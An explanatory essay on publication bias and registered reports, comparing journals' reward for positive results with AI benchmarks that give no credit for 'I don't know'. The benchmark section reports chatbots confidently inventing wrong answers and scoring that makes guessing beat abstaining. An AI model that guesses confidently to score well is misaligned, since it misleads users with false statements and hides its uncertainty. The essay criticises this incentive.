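# What scientific publishing reform can teach about rewarding "I don't know" in AI evaluation

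## What do journals and AI benchmarks reward, and why compare them?

Publication bias is the tendency for studies to be published or not depending on their results. A researcher who tests whether a drug works, or whether a leaflet changes votes, can publish more easily when the answer appears to be yes. AI evaluation has a similar bias. Most standard tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give credit for correct answers and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits doubt. The debate over AI tests is much newer than the one over publication bias, which scientists have documented since the 1950s. Journals have tried several remedies, including registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows its results.

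### Null results and how they go missing

Most quantitative studies in the social and life sciences rely on a significance test. The researcher starts with a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment has no effect, and calculates the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis were true. This probability is called the p-value. If it falls below a threshold, conventionally 5%, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. A null result is one that does not support the researcher's hypothesis, usually because the test found no statistically significant effect.

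A null result can arise because the effect does not exist or because the study was too small to detect it. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists, so a study with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a real effect. This is why *Ten simple rules for good research practice* warns against reading a nonsignificant finding as proof of no effect. A null result provides little evidence about whether an effect exists unless the study had high power.

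In *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) attribute the shortage of published null results to authors, reviewers and editors. Authors need publications to get jobs and tenure, so they give priority to projects with significant coefficients. When reviewers and editors see a null result, they have to decide whether the theory was wrong or the design was poor. They have more possible design flaws to consider than with a positive result, because small samples and noisy measurements can hide a real effect. An author with a significant result can reply that it survived the noise, but an author with a null result can't.

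Authors can also make a null result disappear by analysing the data differently. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach statistical significance. A researcher might drop outliers, add a control variable or look at men and women separately, and each extra analysis is another opportunity for a false positive. Where no effect exists, one test at the 5% level produces a false positive one time in 20, but five independent tests produce at least one about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). *Help us make science better with Registered Reports*, a 2021 editorial in the journal *Scientific Reports*, credits Augustin Cournot with describing p-hacking as early as 1843. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who did much to establish the 5% threshold, wrote approvingly of experimenters "prepared to ignore all results which fail to reach this standard". *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*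 dates this advice to 1926 at the latest.

### The early evidence

The first measurements were simple counts. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* recounts that Sterling examined four psychology journals in 1959 and found that 97% of the articles with significance tests supported the hypothesis under study. A similar analysis in 2010 still put the figure for psychology and psychiatry above 92%. These figures are hard to explain if each paper reported one honest test. The share of significant results could then not exceed the power of the studies, even if every hypothesis were true, so 97% would require psychologists to be almost always right and their experiments to be almost perfectly sensitive. But a count of published papers cannot show how many studies went unpublished or what happened to them.

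Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, named the problem of studies that go unpublished. He described an extreme case in which no effect exists, journals contain the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance, and the other 95% sit in file drawers at the lab. Because nobody could see the unpublished studies, Rosenthal proposed calculating how many studies with an average effect of zero would have to be added to the known ones before the combined result stopped being significant. For one set of 94 studies, the answer was more than 3,200, which seems a comfortable margin.

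This reassurance depends on assuming that the unpublished studies average zero. Parapsychologists used the same kind of calculation on a database of telepathy experiments and concluded that it would take 2,414 unpublished studies to cancel the effect, too many for so small a field to have run. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* reports Scargle's objection that the studies in a file drawer are not a random sample. If researchers publish the positive results, the rest will average below zero, and far fewer hidden studies will be enough to overturn the published conclusion.

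The field needed a complete list of studies, compiled before anyone knew the results. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used one from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. TESS reviews proposals competitively and requires adequate statistical power, so poor quality could not easily explain why a study left no paper. The team followed 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searched for every resulting paper, and wrote to the researchers who ran more than 100 studies for which they found none. They classed a study's results as strong if its researchers thought most of their hypotheses were supported, null if they thought most were unsupported, and mixed if the results fell in between.

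| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |

Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. Most unpublished null results never reached an editor, because researchers didn't write up 31 of the 48 null studies. Among the studies that were written up, the result made no significant difference to whether the paper was published. Of the 17 null papers, 10 (59%) were published in journals or books, compared with 56 of the 87 strong ones (64%).

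This evidence is too weak to rule out bias by the journals, because it covers only seventeen papers and researchers presumably wrote up the null results they thought had the best chance. In counselling psychology, Coursol and Wagner had found in 1986 that journals accepted 80% of 106 submissions with significant results but only half of 28 with null results. Researchers' own explanations matter more. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed replies from researchers who had abandoned a null study. Fifteen had concluded that it could not be published, even when they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects, and two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples. So an editor's preference, or a researcher's belief about it, can shape the literature even if the editor rejects nothing.

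The share of insignificant results that researchers never write up varies. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined later TESS projects and found that researchers still tended to leave such results unwritten, though substantially less often than in the previous decade. *Characterizing the File Drawer* estimates that researchers running trials of programmes for parents write up insignificant effects on test scores at high rates.

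Political science as a whole looks much less healthy. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used a language model to classify about 100,000 articles published in 156 journals since 2010. Of the roughly 40,000 with statistical analysis, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and about 2% reported only null results. For comparison, the paper took an estimate of 25% for average power in the discipline and generously assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses were true. The expected share of significant tests is then 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 20%, which leaves 80% null.

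A paper usually contains several tests, so its abstract has several chances to include a significant result. Even with five independent tests per study, about a third of studies (0.8⁵) should have no significant result. The assumption about true hypotheses is a guess, and abstracts reflect what authors choose to stress as well as what journals accept. But Briggs and colleagues varied their assumptions widely, and a very large gap remained each time.

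### What happens when only the positives survive

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, using studies with 80% power and a 5% significance level. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 give a significant result and 20 do not. Of the 900 false ones, 45 (5%) give a significant result by chance and 855 correctly come out null. If journals publish only the positive results, readers see 125 findings, of which 45 (36%) are false, even though nobody has cheated.

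The file drawer holds 875 null results, of which 855 are correct. In this example, the unpublished work is about 98% accurate and the published work 64%. Publishing the null results would show readers how often such hypotheses fail, though the 45 false positives would still be false. Where several teams had tested the same idea, readers could also see the failures beside the chance success. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models a community that keeps testing a claim until it accepts or rejects it. In the model, the community seldom rejects true claims, but it accepts many false ones as fact unless scientists publish a substantial fraction of their negative results.

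The 36% depends heavily on the inputs. With 25% power, the figure Briggs and colleagues used for political science, there are only 25 true positives and still 45 false ones, so 64% of the findings are wrong. P-hacking has a similar effect. If every researcher tried five independent analyses and reported the best, the 900 false hypotheses would yield about 204 false positives. Two thirds of the published findings would then be wrong, even if the extra analyses detected all 20 of the missed effects.

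The share of true hypotheses matters at least as much. If half of the 1,000 were true, the error rate at 80% power would fall to about 6%. Fields do differ this much. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* reports that half or more of the drugs in large late-stage trials do better than older ones, whereas only 1.2% of the gene-disease associations reported in early candidate-gene studies held up in later large-scale work. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* makes a more basic objection, arguing against sorting scientific claims into true and false at all, and against inferring from low replication rates that most science is wrong. The example is best read as an illustration of how the filter works, not as an estimate of any real field's error rate.

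### Benchmarks and the value of a guess

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. The main score reported is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly.

Language models sometimes produce plausible, confidently stated falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described an investment fund. All three were wrong. A reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked for context. Either response is an abstention,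 the general term for a model's non-answer.

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some indication of how likely it is to be correct. Calibration is the match between stated or implied confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low.

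Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it doesn't reward good calibration. If a model has an answer that is 40% likely to be right, guessing scores 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 40 points and makes about 60 false statements, while a model that always abstains makes no false statements but ranks last. Even a guess that is very unlikely to be right scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where guessing a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct and admitting ignorance has no chance of scoring.

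A model has no career to protect, so benchmarks influence it through its developers. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, designs and versions of a model, and that a technique that reduces false answers but also loses a few correct ones looks like a step backwards. Scoring is only part of their explanation for hallucination. They trace the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text and has no pattern from which to work out an isolated fact such as an obscure birthday. They argue that benchmarks then help the problem persist through the later stages, which are supposed to correct it.

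### A partial likeness

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same argument, likens models to students who guess at hard exam questions. Scientific publishing offers a second comparison, and researchers have measured the effects of attempts to reform it. Journals and benchmarks both reward what looks like a finding over an honest report of uncertainty, and people and models adapt. The TESS researchers who dropped their null studies and the developers who pass over a more cautious model are both responding to what they expect journals and benchmarks to reward.

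The comparison is only partial, though, so any lesson from journals has to be checked against the differences. A null result is often knowledge about the question being studied, as the 855 correct ones in the example were, while "I don't know" is information only about the model. Readers can't see a null result that goes unpublished, but anyone with a benchmark's full results can count the abstentions. Benchmark operators also have an answer key, so they can penalize a wrong answer immediately, whereas a journal editor with 125 positive results cannot tell which 45 are false.

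## How do registered reports remove the reward for a positive result?

Registered reports let journal editors stop rewarding positive results, though editors still can't reward a study for being right. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results are. Reviewers assess the article again once the researchers have their data.

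### Stage 1: a paper without results

Researchers first submit a Stage 1 manuscript, which resembles the first half of an ordinary paper. It contains an introduction, hypotheses, methods, an analysis plan and any pilot results. In *A vaccine against bias*, the cognitive neuroscientist Chris Chambers, who founded the format, lists six criteria for judging this manuscript. Reviewers consider whether the question matters, whether the hypotheses are logical and plausible, and whether the methods are sound and feasible. They also check that another team could repeat the study from the description, that the analysis plan prevents p-hacking, and that the study includes quality checks that would reveal a botched experiment.

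Researchers often can't tell which analysis will suit data they haven't seen. *Registered Reports*, a guide from the American non-profit Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, therefore lets them submit a decision tree that specifies which test they will use depending on how the data look.

Statistical power gets close attention because the promise to publish could otherwise fill journals with null results that nobody can interpret. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cortex, the journal where Chambers introduced the format, requires 90% power at a significance threshold of 2%, or an equally strong Bayesian standard. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* policy sets the minimum at 80%, and Royal Society Open Science has no minimum.

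A sound method does not guarantee acceptance. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that PLOS Biology also judges the importance of the question, while Cortex now asks whether the question is scientifically valid. A journal can be as selective as it likes, provided it chooses papers before the results are known.

If the plan passes, usually after revisions, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, which is the journal's promise to publish the article whatever the results, if the authors follow the approved plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. The authors then usually register the plan in a repository, sometimes under a temporary embargo, and begin collecting data. The Center for Open Science puts the average wait for a final Stage 1 decision at about nine weeks, excluding the time authors spend on revisions. In return for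 the wait, authors hear about problems such as a weak control group while they can still fix them, rather than after the study is finished.

### Stage 2: checking the study against the promise

After collecting the data, the researchers add results and a discussion to the approved introduction and methods. The Stage 2 reviewers, ideally the same people as before, check that the study passed its quality checks and followed its plan, that the hypotheses have not changed, and that the conclusions follow from the data. They do not consider whether the results are novel, are conclusive or support the hypothesis.

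Reviewers also may not reopen the argument about methods. *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) describes "CARKing", or critiquing after the results are known, in which a reviewer who dislikes a finding looks for faults in the design. An editor has no sure way to distinguish this from an honest objection in ordinary review, but it is obvious in a registered report because the reviewer has already approved the design. If someone notices a real flaw at Stage 2, the researchers will usually just have to discuss it as a limitation, unless everyone involved agrees that the error is severe.

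An editor can still reject the paper if the study failed a quality check, the authors strayed too far from the plan, or the write-up has problems they cannot resolve. Small departures are usually negotiable. In a special issue that Nosek and Lakens edited, two teams fell far short of their planned sample sizes, and the editors made them collect more data before accepting the papers. Rejection at this stage is very rare. Chambers and Tzavella gave the rate as zero at three journals where Chambers handled registered reports.

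A badly chosen quality check would bring back the reward for a positive result. In Chambers's example, a study tests whether alcohol impairs mental performance. The researchers could use a questionnaire to check that the drinkers were intoxicated, because if they were not, the experiment would not have tested its hypothesis. They could not require the drinkers to perform worse, because that is the hypothesis. Checks like the questionnaire, which do not depend on the hypothesis being true, are called outcome-neutral.

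The checks are also the main answer to critics who fear that guaranteed publication will make researchers careless, because a team that runs its experiment badly risks failing them and losing the acceptance. They should catch gross failures, such as a drug given at the wrong dose, but they offer less protection against ordinary sloppiness that no one thought to test for.

### Labelling what was not planned

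Authors may run as many unplanned analyses as they like, but they must still report all the planned ones. The Center for Open Science has them put the unplanned ones in a separate section called "Exploratory Analyses". Readers can tell from the label that the p-values there don't carry their usual meaning, because a reader who doesn't know how many tests the authors tried can't allow for the extra chances of a false positive. Reviewers can suggest further analyses, but authors can generally decline.

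Opponents argued in 2013 that preregistration "would put science in chains". Chambers replied that registered reports allow exploratory work and only stop researchers from presenting it as a planned test. Supporters accept, though, that the format offers less to researchers who start without a hypothesis or a settled method.

### The incentive in simple terms

Suppose a publication is worth V to a researcher, and journals accept positive results with probability p and null results with probability q. Turning a null result into a positive one is then worth (p − q) × V. In the counselling psychology figures from 1986, the gap between p and q was 30 percentage points. If the results alone caused that gap, a researcher who reached significance by dropping a few outliers would gain 0.3V.

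After in-principle acceptance, p and q are equal, so the gain is zero no matter how much researchers value publication (V). p and q don't have to be 100%. Some studies will fail their quality checks, but if the checks are outcome-neutral, a study with a null result is no more likely to fail than one with a positive result.

The same reasoning applies to results that are never written up, which account for most of the missing TESS studies. Imagine a researcher who values a published paper at ten weeks of work, needs four weeks to write it, and believes that a null result has a 20% chance of publication. Writing it up has an expected return of two weeks for four weeks' work, so she moves on. In-principle acceptance makes publication almost certain, which raises the expected return to nearly ten weeks, and she has already written half the paper.

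In-principle acceptance removes one motive for p-hacking, and the approved plan makes p-hacking difficult even for a researcher who has other motives.

### What a positive result still earns

Researchers still have strong reasons to want a positive result. Chambers and Tzavella cite research in which clinical trials with negative results received two to ten times fewer citations than trials with positive ones. Journalists can also prefer a surprising discovery to a careful study that found no effect, and a journal's promise to publish either result doesn't bind them or hiring committees.

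A researcher who gets a spectacular result can also withdraw the paper after in-principle acceptance and send it to a more prestigious journal as an ordinary article. The Center for Open Science says that nothing prevents this. Many journals at least make the withdrawal public by publishing a "Withdrawn Registration", which contains the original abstract and a reason for the withdrawal.

Researchers who want a positive result but can't p-hack can still choose a hypothesis that is almost certain to be true. Stage 1 reviewers may unintentionally encourage this, since they judge hypotheses partly on plausibility. But in-principle acceptance also makes risky hypotheses more attractive, because a null result no longer prevents publication. Chambers and Tzavella raise the possibility that researchers use registered reports for riskier ideas, which would complicate any comparison between the results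 of registered reports and those of ordinary papers. We can't tell from the rules alone which tendency is stronger.

### An old idea that found a journal

Chambers proposed the format after a run of rejections. In September 2012 the journal Neuropsychologia rejected one of his papers because an analysis that did not matter to its conclusions was not statistically significant. Soon afterwards Sergio Della Sala, the chief editor of Cortex, invited him to join its editorial board. On 8 October Chambers posted his proposal as an open letter, *Changing the culture of scientific publishing from within* (Chambers, 2012), so that the board would have to defend any refusal in public. The board was divided, but Della Sala supported the plan and the publisher approved it in November. Chambers (2013) announced that Cortex would open to registered reports on 1 May.

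The principle was decades old. Robert Rosenthal, who later named the file drawer problem, suggested in 1966 that reviewers should judge research by its procedures alone. In 1970 William Walster and Anne Cleary derived the same policy from the rule of experimental design that researchers should decide how to treat their data before looking at them. They reasoned that the rule also covers the decision to publish.

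*Registered reports: an early example and analysis* describes how the parapsychologist Martin Johnson started a prototype of registered reports at the European Journal of Parapsychology in the mid-1970s. It lasted 17 years, but mainstream scientists did not notice it. Chambers heard that editors at other journals had turned down similar proposals because they feared that null results would attract few citations and lower their journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles.

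Two other journals joined Cortex in trying registered reports in 2013. Perspectives on Psychological Science began a version for replications, which Dan Simons, Alex Holcombe and others had devised independently. Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens invited proposals to repeat well-known studies for a special issue of Social Psychology. They received 36 preliminary proposals, asked for 24 full ones and accepted 14, and they commissioned one further replication. The issue came out in 2014 and contained some of the first registered reports ever published.

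They also invited at least one author of each original study, if any were alive, to review the plan for repeating it. This let the people with the most to lose object to the test before they knew the result. In March 2014, the Center for Open Science, which Nosek co-founded, set up a committee chaired by Chambers to develop the format. Hundreds of journals now offer registered reports.

### Preregistration without the promise

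People often confuse registered reports with preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the data. Most registered reports involve preregistration, but most preregistered studies are not registered reports. A researcher can preregister a study in an afternoon by filling in a form on a site such as AsPredicted, and nobody reviews the plan or promises to publish the results. Some medical journals peer-review and publish study protocols, but they usually don't promise to publish the results either. The table draws on the comparison by Binney and colleagues.

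| Route | Do reviewers assess the plan? | Does the journal promise to publish the results? | Can authors change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration in a repository | No | No | Yes, but they should disclose changes |
| Published protocol | Yes | Usually not | Yes, but they should disclose changes |
| Standard registered report | Yes | Yes | Only slightly, with the editor's approval |

Preregistration alone makes p-hacking easier to detect, but only if someone compares the paper with the plan. Binney and colleagues note that few, if any, journals require reviewers to do so. Preregistration also doesn't change the difference between p and q, because the editor still sees the results before deciding whether to publish. A researcher who honestly reports a preregistered null result may find it as hard to publish as before.

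### Existing data, independent review and joint funding

The standard format assumes that no data exist, which excludes much research in fields that rely on surveys, medical records or public databases. Most journals that offer registered reports now accept proposals to analyse existing data if the researchers take steps to limit bias. Peer Community In Registered Reports (PCI RR), a non-profit reviewing platform, grades proposals by how much the researchers already know about the data. At Level 6, the standard format, the data do not exist. At Level 3, the researchers have obtained some of the data but not looked at them, and at Level 1, they have seen the key variables but not run the planned analyses. At the lowest levels, they must take precautions, such as using a much stricter significance threshold or giving the analysis to someone who doesn't know which group is which.

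These lower levels weaken one half of the mechanism, because authors who have looked at the data may have chosen a plan they expect to succeed, and the platform has to rely partly on their word about what they have seen. The other half, the promise, is unaffected because reviewers still decide without seeing the results.

PCI RR also separates review from journals. Authors post their manuscript as a preprint, a paper put online before journal publication, and a "recommender" does the work of an editor at both stages. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, the platform publishes the reviews and its recommendation, and authors may then take the paper to a journal. "PCI RR-friendly" journals have agreed to accept recommended papers without further peer review, provided the papers fit their subject and meet their minimum standards. The decision to accept a plan therefore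 rests with an organisation that has no impact factor to protect. To reduce the delay at Stage 1, PCI RR has also introduced scheduled review, in which authors send a one-page summary and reviewers reserve a date for the full manuscript while the authors are still writing it.

Since 2017, some journals have partnered with funders, such as research charities, to assess proposals together. Authors normally need funding before they submit a registered report, so they go through one review for the money and another for publication. In a partnership, the best proposals receive funding and a commitment to publish at the same time. PLOS ONE tried this with the Children's Tumor Foundation, and Nicotine & Tobacco Research tried it with Cancer Research UK. The funder also benefits, because the journal commits to publishing the study before the funder spends any money on it.

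## Did registered reports reduce publication bias?

Registered reports contain far more null results than ordinary articles do, as one would expect if journals keep their promise to publish whatever the results. Most of the evidence comes from psychology, and nearly all of it compares papers whose authors chose the format, so part of the gap may reflect who uses registered reports and what they use them for. Preregistration without a promise to publish has a much weaker record of reducing publication bias.

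### The gap in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) is the best-known comparison. It compares the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported each article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is almost identical to the 97% that Sterling counted in 1959.

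Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* gives the share of null results in registered reports as 66%, when it was 56%. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes the ordinary articles as coming from the same outlets as the registered reports. The second mistake matters more because it makes the comparison look better controlled than it was. Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary articles by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis". They did not match them to the registered reports by journal or topic, as O'Mahony (2023) points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*.

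For a closer comparison, O'Mahony's doctoral thesis matched each of 170 registered reports, from psychology, health and related fields, with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic and design as possible. It also counted every hypothesis in a paper, not just the first. Excluding papers with no identifiable hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary articles. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% in an ordinary article.

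The gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large. Matching probably explains some of the difference. Counting every hypothesis may also explain some of it, because researchers writing an ordinary article can move the hypothesis that worked to the front, while those writing a registered report have to settle the order before seeing any data.

Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted 296 hypotheses in 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine. The data did not support 60.5% of them. They had no comparison group of their own and instead relied on earlier estimates that 5% to 20% of findings in the ordinary literature are null.

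| Study | What it counted | Registered reports | Ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First hypothesis supported | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | All hypotheses, at least partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| O’Mahony | All hypotheses, fully supported | 35% | 62% |
| Allen and Mehler | All hypotheses supported | 39.5% | 80–95% (earlier estimates) |

The three figures for registered reports agree well, but they are not independent. Few registered reports existed at the time, so the studies must have counted many of the same papers.

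### What 44% implies

If each paper reports one honest test of its hypothesis, the share of positive results depends on how many hypotheses are true (T), on statistical power, and on the significance level:

share positive = power × T + significance level × (1 − T)

Suppose the registered reports had 90% power and used a 5% significance level. If T is the share of tested hypotheses that were true, the 44% positive result rate gives 0.44 = 0.9T + 0.05(1 − T), so T = 0.39 / 0.85, or about 46%. Out of 100 hypotheses, the 46 true ones would produce about 41 positive results and the 54 false ones about 3. About 6% of the positive results would therefore be wrong, and about 51 of the 56 null results would be correct.

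The same calculation for the ordinary articles gives T = 107%, which is impossible. As with Sterling's figure, the share of positive results can't exceed the power of the studies. Allen and Mehler report that *Nature Human Behaviour* requires 95% power for significance tests in registered reports, and even that would be too low to produce 96% positive results.

This is the most useful result in the comparison because it doesn't depend on whether the two groups of papers were alike. Null results must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have turned some of them into positive ones.

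The estimate that 46% of the hypotheses were true is much less certain. With only 71 papers, the margin of error on the 44% runs from about 33% to 55%, so T could be anywhere from a third to almost 60%. The estimate also depends on power. Researchers calculate power for an assumed effect size, and if real effects are smaller, their studies will miss more of them than planned.

| Actual power | Share of hypotheses that would have to be true |
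|---|---|
| 90% | 46% |
| 80% | 52% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 44% | 100% |

So a null result in a registered report is good evidence against a hypothesis only if the power calculation was realistic.

The TESS survey experiments help estimate how much of the gap could come from unpublished null results alone. Researchers published 62% of the TESS studies with strong results and 21% of those with null results. If 100 studies produced 44 positive and 56 null results, researchers publishing at those rates would publish about 27 positive and 12 null papers, so 70% of the published papers would be positive. To reach 96% by hiding null results alone, researchers would have to hide 54 of the 56. Either psychologists hide null results far more often than the TESS researchers did, or p-hacking, rewritten hypotheses and safer research questions explain the rest of the gap. Scheel and colleagues suggest that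 less publication bias, fewer inflated false positives, or both, plausibly explain part of the gap, but they do not try to separate these causes.

### Replications, risky ideas and careful authors

Psychologists have often used registered reports for replications, as in the special issue that Nosek and Lakens edited. People tend to replicate findings they doubt, so replications could lower the share of supported hypotheses. In Allen and Mehler's data, the results supported 34.0% of the hypotheses in replications and 45.5% of those in original research. Leaving out the replications would raise the overall share from 39.5% to 45.5%, which is still far below the level in ordinary articles.

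A failed replication can also result from publication bias, if the original finding was a false positive. The replications succeeded 34% of the time, close to the 36% success rate of the Open Science Collaboration, a large team of psychologists that tried to replicate 97 positive findings from leading journals. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (Ellis, 2022) reports the 36% figure alongside results from similar projects in economics, where 61% of positive findings replicated, and cancer biology, where 43% did.

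The guarantee of publication may attract riskier hypotheses, and this explanation is harder to rule out because none of these studies measured how plausible the hypotheses looked beforehand. In O'Mahony's matched sample, riskier hypotheses could in principle account for the whole gap. For ordinary articles to reach 78% positive results with 90% power, 86% of their hypotheses would have to be true, which is high but possible. This estimate is rough because the 78% is an average across papers and includes partial support. If ordinary studies had much lower power, as is likely, the required share would again be impossibly high.

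Registered reports may differ from ordinary papers in who writes them as well as in the ideas they test. Researchers who volunteer for the format may be the kind who would have reported a null result anyway. In that case the format would mostly attract researchers who were already honest, and extending it to everyone would change the literature less than the gap suggests, or perhaps more, because less scrupulous researchers have more to change. Either way, null results would still be missing from the ordinary literature.

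Researchers have found a few more direct signs that behaviour differs. O'Mahony checked 12 registered reports and 12 ordinary articles for HARKing, which means hypothesizing after the results are known and presenting the new hypothesis as a prediction. Some of the ordinary articles but none of the registered reports showed signs of it, though 24 papers are too few to settle much. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* examines the parapsychology journal where Martin Johnson tried the idea in the 1970s, and calls its own evidence of fewer questionable practices there circumstantial.

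### Ratings of quality

A journal could publish more null results by accepting weaker studies, so the quality of registered reports matters. The main evidence comes from a 2021 study by Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues, which the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) summarises. They recruited 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. About half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics and came from the same journals at around the same time.

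Each reviewer assessed one registered report and one matched paper, in random order. They first read the introduction and methods and rated 8 qualities, including the importance of the question and the rigour of the method. They gave these ratings before seeing the results, so an exciting result could not influence them. They then read the results and discussion and rated 7 more qualities. Finally, they saw the title and abstract and made 4 overall judgments.

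Registered reports scored higher on average than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research. On those two criteria, the data are also consistent with ordinary papers doing a little better. The ratings give little support to critics' worry that the format would make research dull.

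Comparing papers by the same lead authors partly addresses the self-selection of careful researchers, but a researcher may still save her best-planned project for a registered report. The ratings are also opinions about quality, and nobody repeated the studies to check whether the better-rated ones were right. The study's two lead authors were current or former staff of the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format. Errington acknowledged that the team had not assigned research to the format at random, and they called for a randomized trial.

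Editors had also feared that null results would get few citations. O'Mahony found little difference in citations between registered reports and matched ordinary articles. Registered reports changed what journals would publish, but in both formats, papers with more positive findings still tended to get more citations.

### Studies of preregistration alone

Journals could replace Stage 1 review with preregistration if recording a plan were enough to remove the bias. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, reviewed the evidence from other disciplines on whether it is enough and found it mixed. Two comparisons in their review suggest less bias in registered studies. One found 48% positive results in registered studies against 66% in ordinary ones, and the other found a median effect size of 0.16 against 0.36. But both grouped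 preregistrations with registered reports, so the registered reports may have produced much of the difference.

Pick and colleagues found only one study of preregistration alone. It compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies from the same years. The preregistered studies did not have a lower proportion of positive results, reliably smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. They did have larger samples and more often included a power calculation. Preregistration seems to have improved researchers' planning without making the published results less positive.

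The amount of detail in a preregistration appears to matter. In economics, researchers have often used registration mainly to record that a study exists, and many entries contain little about the analysis. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics. According to Pick and colleagues, they found that preregistered studies avoided it only when the researchers had written a specific analysis plan, and especially when the plan included a power calculation. Researchers who register only that they "will test whether the programme raises income" can still choose how to measure income, whom to exclude and what to control for, so they can try every combination and still claim to have followed the plan.

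Even a specific plan does little if no one notices when researchers depart from it. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports-science articles published in 19 journals in 2024. Of the 201 preregistered studies it found, 134 stated a hypothesis in the article. For 93 of those 134 (69%), the registration contained no hypothesis or gave a different one. So for most of these 134 articles, the word "preregistered" gave readers no grounds to assume that the hypothesis predated the data.

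The results fully supported the hypothesis in about 45% of the preregistered studies and 57% of the others. Bennett and colleagues call this difference negligible, but their measure of association comes out small when one group is much smaller than the other, as it was here. The data look more favourable to preregistration if we count clearly unsupported hypotheses, which were almost twice as common in the preregistered studies (28% against 15%). The two groups probably also contained different kinds of research, because several of the journals required registration only for clinical trials. Trials may fail more often for reasons unrelated to p-hacking.

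Bennett and colleagues preregistered their own study, which shows how the practice is supposed to work. They predicted that 15% to 25% of the articles would be preregistered, reported that 10% were, and listed each departure from their plan.

### Why a plan may change less than a promise

Ordinary preregistration does not change the gain from a positive result, (p − q) × V, and reviewers seldom have to check the paper against the plan. Researchers therefore have a reason and an opportunity to leave the plan vague or ignore it. Ellis adds that the lack of a promise to publish discourages researchers from preregistering at all, since they may commit to an analysis and end up with a null result that no journal wants.

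Preregistration also looks less effective than it is because it doesn't guarantee publication. Suppose that p-hacking produces 80 positive results in every 100 studies, and that preregistration eliminates p-hacking and cuts the number to 44. If researchers then publish positive and null results at the TESS rates, the share of positive results in print falls only from 92% to 70%. That is a drop of 22 percentage points, compared with 36 across all studies, because most of the new null results go unpublished. A survey of published papers would miss part of the improvement, and readers would still see a larger share of positive results than the studies produced.

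The evidence fits this reasoning but doesn't prove it. Registered reports differ from preregistered studies in several ways. Researchers get advice from reviewers before collecting data, have to meet demanding standards for statistical power, and know that someone will check the final paper against the plan. A journal that did all of this without promising publication might get some of the same results, and no study has yet separated the effects of these features.

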